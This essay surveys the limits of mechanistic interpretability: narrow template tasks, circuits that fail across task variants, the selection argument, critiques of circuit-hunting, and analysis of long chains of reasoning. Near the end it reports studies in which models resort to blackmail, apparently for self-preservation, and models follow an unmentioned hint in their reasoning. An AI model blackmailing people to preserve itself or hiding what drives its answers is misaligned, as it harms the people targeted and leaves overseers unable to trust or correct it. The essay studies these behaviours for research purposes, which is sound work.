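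The tasks studied are narrow. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate interpretability research, includes ten published analyses to replicate. They cover tasks involving indirect objects, acronyms, pronouns and balanced brackets, as well as modular addition and finding the largest number in a list. The paper also includes open-ended questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm, which are closer to ordinary uses of language.

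### What makes a prompt convenient

Almost all research in the field concerns single-token answers, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). The network produces such an answer in one run, so researchers have only one set of logits to trace back. In a longer answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once a model has written "Bucking", it may need only a memorised pair of tokens to add "ham", whatever mechanism produced the first part. Researchers can extend patching to longer answers by measuring its effect on each token in turn, which shows local steps, or on the probability of the whole answer, which captures how the tokens depend on one another.

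Researchers also tend to compare two completions, such as "Mary" and "John", and explain only the difference between their logits. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so they can ignore grammar and study the choice of name. The comparison doesn't explain how the model narrowed 50,000 tokens to two. When someone asks a model for advice, hundreds of first words may be acceptable, and there is no obvious wrong one to compare them with.

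Most studies keep to tasks that the model performs well, since a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it. This also keeps faithfulness scores stable. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) show how these scores can become unstable on ordinary exam questions. On one marketing question, the model's preference for the right answer fell from −0.04 to −0.16 when they corrupted the question. A circuit's preference was 0.10. The usual formula gives this circuit a score of over 200%, because it divides by the small difference between −0.04 and −0.16. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions that the model answers correctly and confidently, but this excludes the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

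Researchers generate prompts from templates. For example, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes using "The {profession} said that" to test whether GPT-2 small continues with a stereotyped pronoun. A template puts the important words in predictable places, so researchers can patch activations between matching positions and average over hundreds of prompts. Short prompts also save computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did not search for circuits on prompts with worked examples, because the extra length would have roughly doubled the computation needed for each search.

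### One task, several mechanisms

Averaging over a set of prompts assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this with 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did.

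One task was to remember which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. The pairs for indirect objects did no better, with 3 of 21 working both ways, but all nine pairs for repeated sequences worked both ways. A pair fails if faithfulness drops by more than sampling noise could explain, which doesn't always indicate a separate mechanism.

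A circuit's high score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't rule out the model using several mechanisms either. When Rai and colleagues mixed additions with box questions, the single circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit they found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the combined circuit's parts came from these two separate circuits.

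### The selection argument

These choices lead to a more general objection:

1. A language model has a vast number of behaviours, and researchers can study only a few.
2. They choose behaviours for which they can write clean prompts and already imagine an algorithm.
3. Those behaviours are more likely than others to have small, readable circuits.
4. When an attempt fails, researchers may switch to another task without publishing the failure.
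5. Published successes are therefore weak evidence about the behaviours that nobody chose.

Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours, of which 100 have clean circuits. Researchers pick 50 that look tractable and find clean circuits for 40 of them. Their success rate is 80%, although only 10% of the model's behaviours have clean circuits. This example doesn't show that the true rate is low in real models, since researchers could get the same 40 successes from a model in which most behaviours have clean circuits. To estimate the true rate, they would have to pick behaviours without regard to how tractable they look, and report every failure.

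Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, calls this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. To keep researchers from choosing tasks that suited their methods, Casper set two puzzles himself. He trained two small networks and asked others to recover the rule he had used to label each one's training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with a reservation.

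The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its rule was to output 1 for images very similar to or very different from one particular image, and 0 for images in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors for both extremes, and Casper counts this as a clear success. The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two groups defined by a short program with square roots and arbitrary thresholds. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that recovering the program from it wasn't feasible. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones, and almost all of the computation happened in its embeddings.

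Casper takes this as a warning against expecting networks to contain neat programs like the one for modular addition. Two puzzles are too few to show which case is more common, and he acknowledges that both were toy problems. The second rule was also an arbitrary mixture of conditions, whereas addition has a regular structure that a network can use.

Wu and Barez tested less convenient tasks, including questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Their main model has about 387,000 connections between components. On astronomy questions, circuits found by a standard search method needed about 100,000 of these connections to do better than a random selection. Using paraphrases of each question, Wu and Barez recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average MMLU question with only 1.3% of the connections, or about 5,000. This shows that small circuits can be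 found outside hand-picked tasks. But the answers are still single letters, each circuit covers only one question, and researchers would still have to explain what its 5,000 or so connections do.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that most behaviours have readable mechanisms. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare language models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might take up a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model should have been enough. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave out these cases, which are often where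 the risks lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and their explanation held only partly when the question format changed. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including that they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

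The compression argument gives strong reason to doubt that a paragraph could summarise a whole model, but weaker reason to doubt that a single behaviour can be explained simply. A model could need terabytes to store facts about millions of things and still retrieve them in a few standard ways. Simple explanations can also cover unusual cases, since researchers correctly predicted unusual errors from the circuits for counting brackets and for indirect objects. However, researchers picked both tasks by hand, so these successes don't rebut the selection argument.

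Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons. This approach is called representation engineering, and Hendrycks helped develop it. Researchers can use such patterns to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest. This may be enough for some safety purposes, but researchers can do it without learning how the model computes anything.

### Toy problems and simple organisms

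A commenter on Casper's article defended toy problems because they take few resources, are accessible to more people and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. The commenter argued that new methods often perform too badly at first to justify large experiments, but researchers can use easy problems to find which methods deserve more work and later discard the solutions that don't scale. Casper replied that toy problems and cherry-picking had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

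To discard what doesn't scale, someone has to test it on a large model. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition work, considers it a crucial mistake to develop hypotheses on toy models and never check them in the language models that people care about. Tests on toy problems can also lead researchers to reject good methods, and would have ruled out exact patching, which later did best on GPT-2 small.

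Another defence is an analogy with biology. Gurnee and colleagues point out that cells and genes must once have seemed hopelessly complex, and that whole disciplines grew up to study them. They expect that people can fully reverse-engineer neural networks with comparable effort. Biologists learned much of what they know from a few convenient species, such as the fruit fly, and Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should play that role for researchers who reverse-engineer models.

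The analogy with model organisms in biology supports concentrating on a few shared subjects, so that results build on one another. Networks are easier to experiment on than animals, because researchers can record every activation without noise and repeat a run exactly. But findings about flies often apply to humans because they share ancestors. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that evolution preserves principles across related species, while artificial networks ordinarily have no true inheritance and may also represent information in a more tangled way than brains do. The modular addition network and Claude have no common ancestor. A toy language model is a better candidate for a model organism, because it has the same kind of architecture, training data and objective as a large one. That may be why induction heads appear in both toy and large language models.

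Even a very simple organism can surprise the people who study it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 8,000 connections between them. Researchers found that it can learn, although it at first seemed to be hardwired and able only to crawl forwards and backwards (*Non-Associative Learning Representation in the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2017).

### From one token to long tasks

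The tasks language models now perform are far longer than the ones researchers have explained. The circuit for indirect objects, for example, explains the choice of one name. The evaluator METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. This is a measure of difficulty, and models usually work faster than people. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, since they are self-contained and have clear criteria for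 success, but a typical long one might still be to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies such chains from a 14-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Finding a separate circuit for each token would produce thousands of circuits per chain but wouldn't directly show which steps determined the answer. The paper therefore analyzes the chains sentence by sentence.

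In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. To explain the model's final answer, a researcher needs to know which later sentences led it to keep or abandon 20.

To measure a sentence's importance in a chain of reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They ignored replacement sentences that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations, perhaps because an earlier plan often determines which calculation comes next. The method takes a lot of computation. If new continuations are about as long as the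 original, writing 100 from each sentence of an average chain takes about 30 million tokens.

Removing a sentence may also have little effect, because the model can make the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer returned. They tested this on a scenario where models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, while plans mattered more. The models' stated motive was therefore a poor guide to what caused their behaviour.

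A model's written reasoning can also omit a cause entirely. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they picked a response that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied more and more of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more, and the increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning.

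One sentence in a chain of thought can make up for the loss of another, much as attention heads do. If the chain states the same result twice, hiding only one of the statements may change little. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that can also use the results of other interventions, such as hiding several sentences at once.

A full explanation of a long answer would have to cover the range of chains of thought the model could have written, how each sentence affects later ones, and influences that the text never mentions, and connect all this to the network's components. Bogdan and colleagues began to make that connection by finding "receiver" attention heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, especially plans, doubts and checks. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. But the attention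 a sentence received from them correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22 on average).
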